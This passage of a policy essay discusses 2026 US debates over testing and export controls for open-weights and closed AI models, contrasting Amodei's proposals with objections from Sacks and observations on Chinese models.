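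The first two would slow the development of powerful models in China, whether or not their developers published them. Amodei was most worried about authoritarian governments overtaking the United States, and he thought a model trained secretly for the Chinese military could be more dangerous than any public one. Chip controls also follow from his 2023 testimony, where he said securing the supply chain would give the country "enough breathing room" to set strict standards for its own companies.

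Testing was the measure aimed directly at misuse. Amodei still believed open-weights models might carry a higher risk, for much the same reasons as in 2023, but he wanted tests to show whether a particular model was dangerous and whether its developer could reduce the danger. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt.

He did not specify what should happen to a model that failed. If its developer could not publish it, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on some open-weights models, though a much narrower ban than the government was considering. The tests would also need to cover altered copies.

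Amodei and the signers disagreed most clearly about defence. He doubted that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, his example, a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine could take years. The signers had written about cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model may find and repair a flaw within days. An open model could therefore be a net benefit in cybersecurity and a serious danger in biology, so a single rule for all open-weights models would be unsuitable for one of the two fields.

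### Testing without China

An executive order of 2 June 2026 introduced a voluntary form of testing, in which the government can review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, according to Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. On 3 August, officials announced that they had finished the framework for these reviews but did not disclose its contents. Developers can still decline a review and release their models, which matters more for open weights because the government can't recall them after release.

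The government has more control over closed models than over open-weights ones. It had already used that control on 12 June, when the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. No order to Moonshot or Meta could withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

That power has a drawback. In August 2026 Warner signed a letter by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and three other Democrats, who warned that inconsistent rules for American models would push customers towards foreign ones, including Chinese models. In 2023 he had warned that American releases would help foreign governments. The two warnings are compatible, but the earlier one supports limiting what American companies publish, while the later one supports making American models dependable enough that customers stay with them.

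Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that price and the freedom to fine-tune were the main reasons companies chose Chinese models. If he is right, clearer American rules would win back only some of those customers. The freedom to fine-tune also lets users remove safeguards, so an American developer can't match Chinese open models on that freedom without accepting the same risk.

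David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, rejected the idea of a testing agency. Fortune (2026) reported that he called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not adopt the same constraints.

Amodei had accepted part of this objection in advance. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thought limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons might be possible because China would be in danger too. At the 2023 hearing, Bengio had similarly called China the first country the United States needed to agree with on safety measures.

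Without such an agreement, American testing could still delay the spread of a dangerous ability if American developers reached it first, but only until a foreign developer published a comparable model. In 2023, when Russell told senators that Chinese companies were mostly building inferior copies of American systems, that delay might have been long. After Kimi K3 it could be much shorter, although even a few months might be enough to repair vulnerable software.

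Sacks may also have been too certain about what China will do. Bresnick saw early signs that Chinese officials were debating whether to keep their country's most advanced models from foreign users. Their motive might be economic advantage rather than safety, but such a restriction would still leave fewer powerful models that anyone could download.
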